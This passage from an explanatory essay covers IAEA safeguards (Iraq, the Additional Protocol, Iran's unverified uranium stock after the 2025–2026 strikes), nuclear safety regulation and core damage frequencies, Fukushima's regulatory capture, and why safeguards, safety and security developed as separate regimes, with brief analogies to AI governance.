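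After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's government also ordered a crash programme to divert some of the declared reactor fuel and extract its highly enriched uranium for a single bomb. The plan relied on the long gap between inspections. Allied bombing interrupted it in January 1991, and inspectors learned of it only in 1995.

The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" at an undeclared site, but it had not used that right in Iraq. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused.

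Iraq's deception led to two important reforms, one of which required states to give earlier notice of new plants. States previously had to submit a plant's design about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Under a revised rule, modified Code 3.1, they must submit it as soon as they decide to build, according to the IAEA Director General's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

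The other was the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text for it in 1997. The Protocol's principal author, the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood, explains in RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) that routine inspections deal with nuclear material and facilities, while the Protocol gives the IAEA information about the whole fuel cycle and access to the places involved, including workshops that make centrifuges. If inspectors know roughly how many centrifuges a country can make, they can ask where all the centrifuges are. They can also visit at short notice and take swabs.

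The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA test whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary. For states without it, the IAEA can usually conclude only that the nuclear material they declared has stayed in peaceful use.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it is to call for a remedy and inform all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute. The Board can also cut off IAEA assistance. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states recognised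 by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under the standard agreement, the Board can go to the Security Council without proving that a state has diverted anything. It can do so if the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Without this provision, a government could protect itself by shutting inspectors out.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found both that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations, and that inspectors could not rule out diversion. It repeated both findings on 10 June 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, in the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*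 (Murphy, 2026).

Almost 15 months passed between the first of these findings and the report to the Security Council. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn highly enriched uranium into bomb parts within three weeks.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's finding of June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks started, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of this most enriched part, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. If all of it was at the full 60 per cent:

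**440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg = about 10.6 significant quantities**

News agencies use this measure when they write that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, as a February 2026 report on the Indian site ThePrint did.

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of June for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, as Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

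The IAEA wrote in June 2026 that it could not provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because inspectors had been unable to visit the workshops that make them since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1.

Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant share of Iran's most enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, in central Iran, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic around an entrance, but they cannot show what the vehicles are carrying. The IAEA first raised the traffic with Iran in February and mentioned it again in its report of 13 November. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on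 Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that inspectors fear Iran may be moving uranium to a new enrichment plant in the area.

Iran told the IAEA about that plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to send design information as soon as it decided to build the plant.

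By late 2026 inspectors had access to only one site in Iran, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. Grossi told the Board in November that all the inspections in the previous quarter had been there (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's stock for a year and a half.

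Iran blames the disruption to normal safeguards on the countries that bombed it. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, argued in November that holding Iran responsible amounted to blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

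The bombing ended the inspections, and the IAEA accepts that it created an unprecedented situation. But the agency holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and Grossi has said that no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites. Iran's argument does little to explain why it has also kept inspectors out of undamaged research reactors. In November, Grossi said that Iran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider deal, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

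None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium. Some or all of the material may still be where inspectors last saw it, or under rubble. If inspectors return and measure close to 440.9 kilograms, that will remove most of the doubt about this part of the stock. If they find 380 kilograms, they will have to work out whether the other 60 or so, enough for more than one significant quantity, are buried, lost or in a hidden plant.

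The memorandum that ended the war in June 2026 provides for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Iran and the United States disagreed from the start about whether it committed Iran to inspections, and in November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal. If the dilution happens, it will matter whether inspectors measure the uranium first. Matthew Sharp, a former American official, told RFE/RL that if they do, they can check the diluted product with simple arithmetic. If they see only the diluted product, they will find it much harder to tell how much uranium there was at the start, or whether Iran has kept some back.

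## How do nuclear safety rules govern the operation of a plant?

In almost every country, the operator of a nuclear plant has to prevent accidents, a national regulator decides whether the operator's precautions are good enough, and no international body can shut the plant down. At Iran's Bushehr power plant, for example, IAEA inspectors check that the declared fuel is still there, but the operator and Iran's own regulator, not the inspectors, judge whether the reactor is safe to run.

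### Operator, regulator and licence

The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) places the "prime responsibility" for safety on the operator of a facility. Firms that the operator hires to design, build or maintain its reactor have their own duties, but the operator cannot delegate this responsibility to them. The regulator does not take on the responsibility by approving the plant. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* defines a licence as an authorization "to have the responsibility" for a plant.

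The regulator needs legal powers, money and staff who understand the technology. It must also be independent of the operator and of anyone else who might put pressure on it. If the state owns the plant, the branch of government that runs it must be separate from the branch that regulates it. These principles bind a state only in projects that the IAEA assists.

Licensing covers a plant's whole life. The IAEA's draft guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2024) lists the stages as siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. A regulator can therefore object to a bad site before construction begins. Approval is not permanent, because the operator has to reassess the plant as equipment ages, standards change or accidents elsewhere reveal new problems.

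### The safety case

A safety case is the operator's written argument, backed by evidence, that its plant is safe enough. Under the IAEA's principles, the operator may build and start up a plant only after showing "to the satisfaction of the regulatory body" that its safety measures are adequate. Some AI researchers want developers to write similar safety cases for their models.

Part of a safety case might deal with losing the outside electricity supply. The operator would have to:

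1. identify what could cut the power lines, such as a storm or an earthquake
2. calculate how long the fuel could go without cooling
3. show that the backup generators would start and keep running
4. show that whatever cut the lines would not also disable the generators
5. explain what staff would do if the generators failed anyway

No plant can reduce the risk to zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. The IAEA asks for the highest level of safety that an operator can reasonably achieve without unduly limiting the plant's use. Britain similarly expects operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", with numerical targets to help the regulator decide. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the British figures. Accidents at a new site should expose a person living nearby to no more than a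 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Once that risk is below one in a million, the regulator will generally not spend resources pressing for further reductions. Between those figures, the operator and regulator can argue about whether another improvement is worth its cost.

### Barriers between the fuel and the public

In most power reactors, radioactive material has to get through four barriers to reach the public. The ceramic fuel pellets hold most of it. Sealed metal tubes surround the pellets, and a thick steel vessel and its pipes contain the tubes and the cooling water. A strong containment building encloses all of this. There are also emergency plans, including evacuation, in case the barriers fail. This is defence in depth again, as in physical protection, but these barriers are meant to contain dangerous material rather than stop thieves.

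The barriers depend on cooling, so a cooling failure can break several of them in turn. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel's radioactivity continues to produce heat. If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils away, the metal tubes holding the fuel overheat and react with steam to make hydrogen, and the fuel melts. The molten fuel can damage the reactor vessel, and the hydrogen can explode.

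For this reason, the IAEA wants the levels of protection to be independent of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses outside power once every ten years and has three emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, the plant loses all power with a frequency of

**1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = once in 10 million years.**

Now suppose all three generators are in the same basement, and a flood fills it once in 1,000 years. The flood is 10,000 times more likely than independent failures to disable all three, and adding a fourth generator to the basement would not reduce the risk from flooding.

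### Core damage frequency

Analysts combine such calculations into a core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that an accident will damage a reactor's core. They list the events that could start an accident, trace which safety systems might then fail, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. They then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do.

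The usual target for existing reactors is about one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A presentation from Bern University of Applied Sciences traces this figure to the US regulator in 1982 and to an IAEA advisory group in 1988. Gordon and colleagues list this target for existing plants in several countries, but Finland aims for 1 in 100,000, and the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no figure. New plants often have to meet a target ten times stricter.

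The IAEA counted 415 reactors in operation in January 2026. If each had exactly the usual target frequency, the world could expect

**415 × 1/10,000 = 0.0415 damaged cores a year, or one every 24 years.**

The table repeats the calculation for stricter targets, treating accidents at different reactors as independent.

| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Example of its use | Average time between damaged cores, 415 reactors | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
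|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Existing plants in China and South Korea | 24 years | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | New plants in China and South Korea | 241 years | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | All plants in the Netherlands | 2,410 years | 1% |

A risk that looks tiny for one reactor is thus substantial across all the world's reactors. Analysts noticed this in the 1970s, when the Rasmussen report, an American study, suggested that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to GlobalSpec's textbook chapter *Nuclear Safety*, with some 500 reactors that meant one every 40 years, more often than people had implicitly assumed.

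The historical record is a weak test of the target. The world's reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026, so at the target rate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, about two cores would have been damaged. The three best-known accidents damaged five: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. At the target rate, the chance of three or more independent accidents would have been 34 per cent, and the chance of five or more only 6 per cent. But the three at Fukushima were not independent, and many of the reactors in the record are older than the target.

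Core damage also does not always cause a disaster outside the plant. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept nearly all the dangerous material in. Regulators therefore often set a separate, lower target for the chance of a large release, such as 1 in 100,000 for existing plants in China and Hungary.

These estimates leave out important risks. The IAEA's 2024 guide to calculating core damage frequency excludes malicious acts, including sabotage. It covers the reactor and its spent fuel pool but not other radioactive material on the site, such as fuel in a separate store. Analysts may calculate the risk of several reactors failing together, but Gordon and colleagues still describe combining risks across a site as an emerging challenge. The estimates also depend on their assumptions. If engineers underestimate how high a tsunami could be, their estimate will be too low, however carefully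 they do the rest.

### The conventions after Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not publicly admit the Chernobyl accident for almost three days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident could send significant radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a state ask other members and the IAEA for help. Members must respond promptly to a request but may refuse it.

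Both conventions deal with the aftermath of an accident, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in 1994, aims to prevent one. Its drafters wanted countries with poorly protected Soviet-designed reactors to join. *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report on the draft from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes the convention as "incentive-oriented": it asks members to follow general principles, such as having an independent regulator, and sets no detailed technical standards. It also gives nobody the right to inspect a plant or penalise a member.

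Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety review each other's work, normally every three years. Each government writes a national report on how it has carried out its obligations, other members send written questions, and groups of countries discuss the answers in Vienna. The Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) on the April 2026 meeting records 98 members, 37 of which had nuclear power plants running, under construction or permanently closed. Members exchanged 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. The groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions.

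Thirteen members submitted no report, but this matters less because none of them has a nuclear power plant. Bangladesh's failure to answer the written questions it received is more worrying, because it was building its first plant. The other members could note this publicly but could not compel a reply. Each group also has to agree on its review of a country by consensus, which may soften the criticism. Iran has not joined, so its Bushehr plant is outside the process.

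The Convention also assumes that a government controls the plants on its territory. One member told the 2026 meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says Russia's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant prevents Ukrainian authorities from regulating it effectively.

### Why operators share accident reports

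Serious accidents are too rare for a company to learn from its own. An operator with five reactors that only just met the usual target for core damage would expect to damage one core in 2,000 years, so it has to learn from smaller failures and from other companies' plants, many of which have similar equipment. The IAEA's principles ask operators to analyse and share near misses as well as accidents.

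In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the staff to cut back the emergency cooling water before they found the fault. They prevented serious damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. In 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the staff made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. American operators then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to share reports of such incidents. Operators around the world set up a similar association after Chernobyl.

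Operators also have a selfish reason to help their competitors, because an accident at one company's plant can turn the public and regulators against all of them. After Fukushima, Japanese companies that had no part in the accident had to stop their reactors. Sharing safety information usually carries little risk, because hazards such as earthquakes, unlike attackers, cannot exploit it. But a company may still fear lawsuits, costly repairs or embarrassment. In Japan, covering up small accidents had become accepted practice, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) by NAIIC, a commission that the country's parliament set up.

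### Fukushima and the regulator's independence

Three reactors were running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant when a huge earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. They shut down automatically, but the earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, cooling pumps and wiring. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that damage to the core of Unit 1 began about three hours after the tsunami. The cores of Units 2 and 3 followed within three days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

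NAIIC concluded that the accident was "manmade". TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and NISA did not force it to.

NISA had also told operators that they did not need to consider a total power failure, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked them to explain in a report why this was reasonable. This reversed the order of a safety case, since the regulator had accepted the conclusion before it saw the argument. The commission obtained the evidence only by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

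NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission called NISA's independence from politicians, the promoting ministries and the operators "a mockery". It found "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control, and blamed this partly on NISA's lack of expertise. TEPCO resisted new rules because they could interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

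The evidence about power failures strongly supports this finding. The report is less convincing where the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, attributes the disaster to Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience". A regulator in any country could become too close to its industry, and the commission's formal conclusions blame organisations and rules. The commission could not inspect the reactors, so it could not determine whether the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. On remedies, it said only that American security measures adopted after 11 September 2001 might have prevented the accident.

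Japan had belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety since it came into force. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the regulator and bodies that promote nuclear energy, yet NISA had remained inside the ministry through years of peer review. In 2015 the members met to consider amending the Convention but instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, a set of non-binding principles.

Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the ministry in 2012. The commission had warned that new names and new people would not be enough, and that the regulator also had to become more open, more expert and willing to oppose the industry.

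## Why are the three regimes separate?

The first plans for controlling nuclear energy treated theft, diversion and accidents together. An American proposal of 1946 would have given all dangerous nuclear work to one international authority, and the IAEA's founding statute of 1956 gave a single agency some part in preventing all three. The present division came later, partly because of the nature of the dangers and partly because of the order in which crises occurred.

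### The 1946 plan for a single authority

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of nuclear energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and made David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, their chairman. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. It begins with the obvious idea of banning nuclear weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban.

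The consultants unanimously rejected relying on inspections of nationally run plants. Much of the work is the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every lawful plant for signs of bad faith. One nationally run enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question its staff regardless of rank. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also thought an agency with no research of its own would fall behind, and could not search for a type of factory it had never heard of.

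The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries and companies could operate less dangerous reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the authority in a form unsuitable for bombs. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because a government would break the rules just by opening its own uranium mine, whatever it meant to do with the ore. Today's inspectors have the harder task of finding out whether material is missing from a permitted plant.

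Under this plan the same organisation would have run the plants, guarded them and looked for diversion. The consultants wanted the same people to work on development and control, so that they could design plants that were easy to check. They admitted that any guards could be little more than "a token" against the country where a plant stood, so they proposed spreading the plants around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones. The consultants gave little attention to accidents, and by a "safe" reactor they meant one that would be hard to use for weapons.

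The United States put an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union feared that it would preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, and in December declined to endorse it. Governments therefore kept control of their own nuclear plants, and every later regime has had to accommodate national control.

### From one agency to three regimes

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest international agency in December 1953. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and later became one of its senior officials, recalls in *Looking back* that its chief purpose was to reduce the American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow.

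The statute seems written for an agency that expected to hold a lot of nuclear material. It requires the IAEA to protect whatever material it possesses against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and to avoid concentrating it in any one country or region, much as the 1946 consultants had wanted. It also specifies that "staff" includes guards. In projects the agency assists, the same inspectors are to check for military use and for compliance with health and safety measures.

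These powers mostly depended on material and projects passing through the agency. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the political and technical climate had changed so much by 1958 that the IAEA could not begin some of its main tasks. It never came to store and supply the world's nuclear material, and instead took on new work as particular events alarmed its members.

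| Regime | Event | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | France and China acquired nuclear weapons (1960 and 1964) | Approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), with inspections of all peaceful nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons |
| Safeguards | Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme (1991) | Agreed the Additional Protocol (1997) |
| Nuclear safety | Accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) | Agreed conventions on accident warnings and assistance (1986), then on preventing accidents (1994) |
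| Physical protection | The Soviet Union broke up (1991); terrorists attacked the United States (2001) | Extended the physical protection convention to domestic sites and sabotage (2005) |

Vial (2021), who was deputy head of France's safeguards authority, writes in *The French Touch of the 3S Concept* that safeguards developed first, then safety, then security. This order fits the regimes as a whole better than it fits their treaties, because the physical protection convention opened for signature in 1980, 14 years before the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But the 1980 convention mainly concerned transport, and it took two shocks, the Soviet collapse and the attacks of September 2001, to widen it. *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (Bunn, 2000) traces the attention to "loose nukes" to conditions after the Soviet collapse. According to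 Bunn and Steinhausler, in *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*, the United States had sought international standards for decades before the 2001 attacks made the need for them "strikingly apparent".

Fischer noticed that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance while things went well, and gave it more to do when things went badly. Each reform therefore dealt with the latest failure. Governments had no particular reason to reconsider how inspectors count plutonium after Chernobyl, or to reconsider reactor design after Iraq. This explains the timing of the regimes, but not whether there were also good reasons to keep them separate.

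### Different adversaries and different thresholds

One reason is that a method that works against one danger may be useless against another. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) compares how a state protects its material with how the IAEA checks on the state. A gang of thieves has modest resources and has to get into a building whose owner, staff and fences are there to keep it out. A state that is diverting material already owns the building and employs the staff, and it may have a million times as many people and as much money as the gang.

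Security and safeguards can use the same camera for different purposes. A plant's guards mount it on their own wall to watch for intruders, while IAEA inspectors mount it on a wall that belongs to the suspect, who can get at it after the inspectors leave. Johnston and Maerli complained that, despite this difference, the IAEA had adopted seals developed for American domestic use with only minor changes. Guards also have to react within minutes, whereas inspectors may take months to find and analyse signs of cheating. Safety differs from both because an accident involves no adversary.

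The thresholds for plutonium show the same difference. A store needs the highest category of physical protection once it holds 2 kilograms, but a significant quantity under safeguards is 8 kilograms. For uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the figures are 5 and 25 kilograms. The two thresholds cannot both be correct measures of how much material is dangerous.

Security and safeguards use different thresholds because they have different purposes. Governments use the 2-kilogram threshold to decide how strongly to guard a store before anything has happened. Two kilograms is too little for a standard first bomb, but guards should still stop a thief from taking it, since he may already have 6 from somewhere else. Inspectors use the 8-kilogram figure to determine how large a loss they must be able to notice. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation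 of safeguards culture* explains that the IAEA planned its checks at each type of plant around the plausible ways of removing at least one significant quantity.

A lower threshold is also harder to apply in safeguards than in physical protection. A vault that keeps a gang from taking 8 kilograms will usually keep it from taking 2, but measurements are less likely to detect a smaller loss. In the earlier example of a large reprocessing plant with monthly balances, inspectors had a 33 per cent chance of an alarm if the state took 8 kilograms. If it took 2 kilograms, the chance would be about 9 per cent, not far above the 5 per cent rate of false alarms. This explanation for the gap between the 8-kilogram significant quantity and the 2-kilogram protection threshold is inferred from how the two figures work, and both are open to dispute. Cochran's proposal to cut the significant quantity by a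 factor of about eight would put it below the protection threshold.

These differences don't require separate institutions. Police forces deal with both burglars and fraudsters, and Britain and Canada each have a single regulator that handles theft, accidents and the domestic side of safeguards. It can also be hard to tell whether thieves or a government diverted nuclear material. If a government announced that thieves had taken 8 kilograms of plutonium, it might be reporting a theft or covering up its own diversion, and investigators would need much the same evidence in either case. Different dangers call for different expertise and equipment, but one organisation can keep these in separate departments.

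### The state as guard and suspect

A merged national regulator could not reliably assure other countries that its own government is not diverting nuclear material. In physical protection, other countries can mostly rely on a government's wish to keep its plutonium from thieves. In safeguards, the government itself is the suspect, so they have little reason to trust its word that nothing is missing. Johnston and Maerli point out that an employee who helps thieves is probably betraying his country, while one who helps to hide a diversion may be obeying its orders. A national inspector could be under such orders too.

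When Vial wrote, French officials carried out more than 1,800 safety inspections and about 150 security inspections a year, but no safeguards inspections of their own. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community, carried out 334 safeguards inspections in France in 2019. Officials from the French safeguards authority, a committee under the prime minister, or from its technical institute accompanied the inspectors on some of these. Vial writes that France did none of its own because the international inspections were already numerous and thorough. But French inspections could not have replaced them anyway, because other countries would still have had to take France's word for the results.

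This is a good reason for outsiders to verify nuclear material accounts, but it doesn't justify ignoring physical security. An inspector counting containers in a vault could also report that the door does not close. The IAEA's statute already has its inspectors check health and safety as well at the projects it assists. The security failures at Y-12 suggest that reports on physical security would be useful.

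The obstacle to merging nuclear security into safeguards is mainly political. Findlay (2024), in *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime*, calls international security inspections a "non-starter" and expects member states to overwhelmingly oppose any merger. The state's double role explains why safeguards have to be international. Physical protection stays national because governments insist that it does, though they reasonably worry that foreign inspectors might leak its weak points.

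### Openness in safety and secrecy in security

The worry about leaks also motivates a third argument for separation. Safety depends on operators sharing their mistakes, but details of a site's security could help a thief, so states usually keep guard numbers, response times and shipment dates secret. Vial describes transparency as the "key word" of French safety law, which requires information about a plant to be public from a company's first plans until the site closes. Confidentiality is similarly central to French security law.

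Safeguards need yet another arrangement. Inspectors have to explain their equipment to the government they are checking because, as Johnston and Maerli note, that government may refuse to allow devices it does not understand into its plants.

But safety work also involves secret information. A saboteur could use a safety case that explains which pumps and cables would have to fail together before the fuel melts. In France, a company that wants to build a plant must include in its safety report the consequences of accidents that it has studied under the security rules. The safety authority needs the security department's data to judge the report, and the law protects the confidential parts. If two bodies can share secrets in this way, a single body could also handle both open and secret information by restricting some files to some of its staff.

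Secrecy can also go too far. *Strengthening Nuclear Security Against Post-September 11 Threats of Theft and Sabotage* (Bunn and Bunn, 2002) called for enough transparency about security to give other countries confidence that the material was safe. A government could publish its rules, the date of its last outside review and whether it had fixed the faults, without revealing which fence was weak. So the need for secrecy is a reason to control who reads certain documents, but only a weak reason to keep the regimes separate.

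### Keeping security out of disarmament disputes

Findlay, a nuclear policy researcher at the University of Melbourne, gives a diplomatic reason for separation. Meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty regularly stall over the Middle East, the failure of the nuclear-weapon states to disarm, and complaints that the treaty discriminates between countries with and without the bomb. Nuclear security has mostly avoided these disputes. The IAEA's General Conference passes a separate resolution on it every year, after some haggling over the wording. Findlay regards this resolution as a "firewall" that keeps the other disputes from derailing the agency's practical work on security. President Obama similarly kept disarmament out of the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010 by choosing the guests and the agenda.

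There is some evidence that the firewall is useful. The draft final document of the treaty's 2020 review conference contained a substantial passage on nuclear security, including cybersecurity and protection against sabotage. The conference never adopted the document, so the passage failed too. Findlay is even more worried about the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has negotiated nothing on its agenda since 1996, and would not want it "anywhere near" nuclear security.

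Findlay's own survey also contains evidence on the other side. Delegates discussed nuclear security at a 2023 preparatory meeting for the next review conference, and the draft summary recorded no disagreement on the core issues, although it recorded serious disagreements about non-proliferation. Security stayed uncontroversial there without a separate forum. Findlay suggests this is because other countries may criticise a government for careless security but do not generally suspect it of planning to misuse the material. If so, security is uncontroversial largely because of its subject matter, and it would remain so even if it were discussed to some extent alongside the other issues.

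Nuclear security may also be less contentious because its regime demands so little. Governments have less to fight about when nobody has the right to inspect them, and a proposal for compulsory security inspections would probably start the kind of dispute Findlay wants to avoid. The firewall between the regimes broke down in Ukraine after Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The IAEA's Director General began reporting on safety, security and safeguards there together, which the agency had never done for a member state. Findlay still advises caution, because the war also raises disputes about nuclear threats and international law that could crowd out routine security work.

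### How much of the division was designed?

The boundary around safeguards is the one most plausibly based on a principle. Once governments had kept their dangerous plants, only outsiders could credibly check that they were not diverting material, so any workable system would have needed that boundary somewhere. Nobody designed it in 1946, when the consultants hoped to take those plants away from governments altogether.

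The boundary between safety and security owes much more to history. The IAEA's security office began in the department that runs safeguards. In 2002 the agency moved it to the safety department, where it joined the work on securing radioactive sources, which had previously counted as a safety matter. Findlay thinks that combining the two was helpful but that the move cut the office off from safeguards. It would be odd for the same office to move between departments like this if the nature of the dangers fixed the boundaries. Countries vary just as much in how they divide the work.

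Vial defends the French system of separate bodies as robust, and says the principles behind each field are different and should remain so. She also describes the system as a product of national history and choices. She worked for one of those bodies. Even in France, one central set of accounts for nuclear material serves both security and safeguards.

The case for copying a boundary depends on which of these two origins it has. A boundary that follows from a conflict of roles should carry over to any field where the party that guards something dangerous is also one that others have reason to suspect. A boundary left behind by a series of crises may still be convenient, but it shows only that people can work with it, not that a unified system would do worse. The world has never tried anything like the authority that the 1946 consultants proposed.

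The nuclear precedent is weaker for AI than it first appears. The well-founded nuclear boundary separates those who guard nuclear material from the outsiders who check whether they are cheating. The proposed AI boundary instead separates two tasks, protecting weights and preventing abuse by customers, and the company is supposed to be the defender in both.

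## Where do the nuclear regimes conflict, and what do they leave uncovered?

A nuclear plant's operator has to satisfy all three regimes with the same doors, records and staff, so a measure taken for safety, security or safeguards can help or hinder the other two. Specialists call each point where this happens an interface. Good design can resolve many of the conflicts, but resolving others depends on officials sharing information that they have reasons to keep secret. American and Japanese regulators handled this badly before the Fukushima accident. Some dangers fall outside the regimes, either because governments exempted their weapons programmes or because the people who wrote the rules did not have copied designs and invading armies in mind.

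### Records that serve inspectors and guards

The accounts of nuclear material that a plant keeps for international inspectors are also useful to its guards and safety staff. Williams, Cipiti and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces*, quote Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, who points out that a system that tracks material almost in real time also shows guards where it is and helps safety staff control it. In a study of safety and security at power plants, the IAEA's safety advisory group noted that inspectors' seals and cameras may help to detect a theft, although they are not there to prevent one (IAEA, 2010).

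Inspectors, guards and operators need different levels of detail, however. Some new reactor designs run on thousands of fuel balls called pebbles. Williams and colleagues, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, suppose for illustration that 2,000 pebbles contain one significant quantity. Losing one pebble would then be a loss of 0.05 per cent of a significant quantity, so inspectors could count whole canisters. For guards, one missing spent pebble matters a great deal, because someone could use it in a device that scatters radioactive material. The operator also has to measure every pebble that leaves the core to decide whether to put it back. A system that tracks each pebble would serve all three purposes, but one that met only the inspectors' needs could miss the theft of a single pebble.

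### Sabotage and the choice of rooms to guard

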